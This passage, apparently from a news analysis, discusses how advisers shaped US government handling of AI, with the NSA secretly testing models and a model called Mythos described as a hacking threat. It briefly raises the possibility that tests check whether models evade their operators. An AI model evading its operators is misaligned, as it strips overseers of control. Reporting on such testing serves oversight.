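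The messengers probably influenced how the government treats AI more than whether it worries about losing control of it. Intelligence officials now have a leading role, and the NSA tests models in secret, much as Beall wanted. But others had reasons to choose the same agencies, since Mythos was a hacking threat and the NSA is the government's main center of hacking expertise. If the secret framework also has the NSA test whether models evade their operators, the government has adopted more of Beall's request than the published order suggests.
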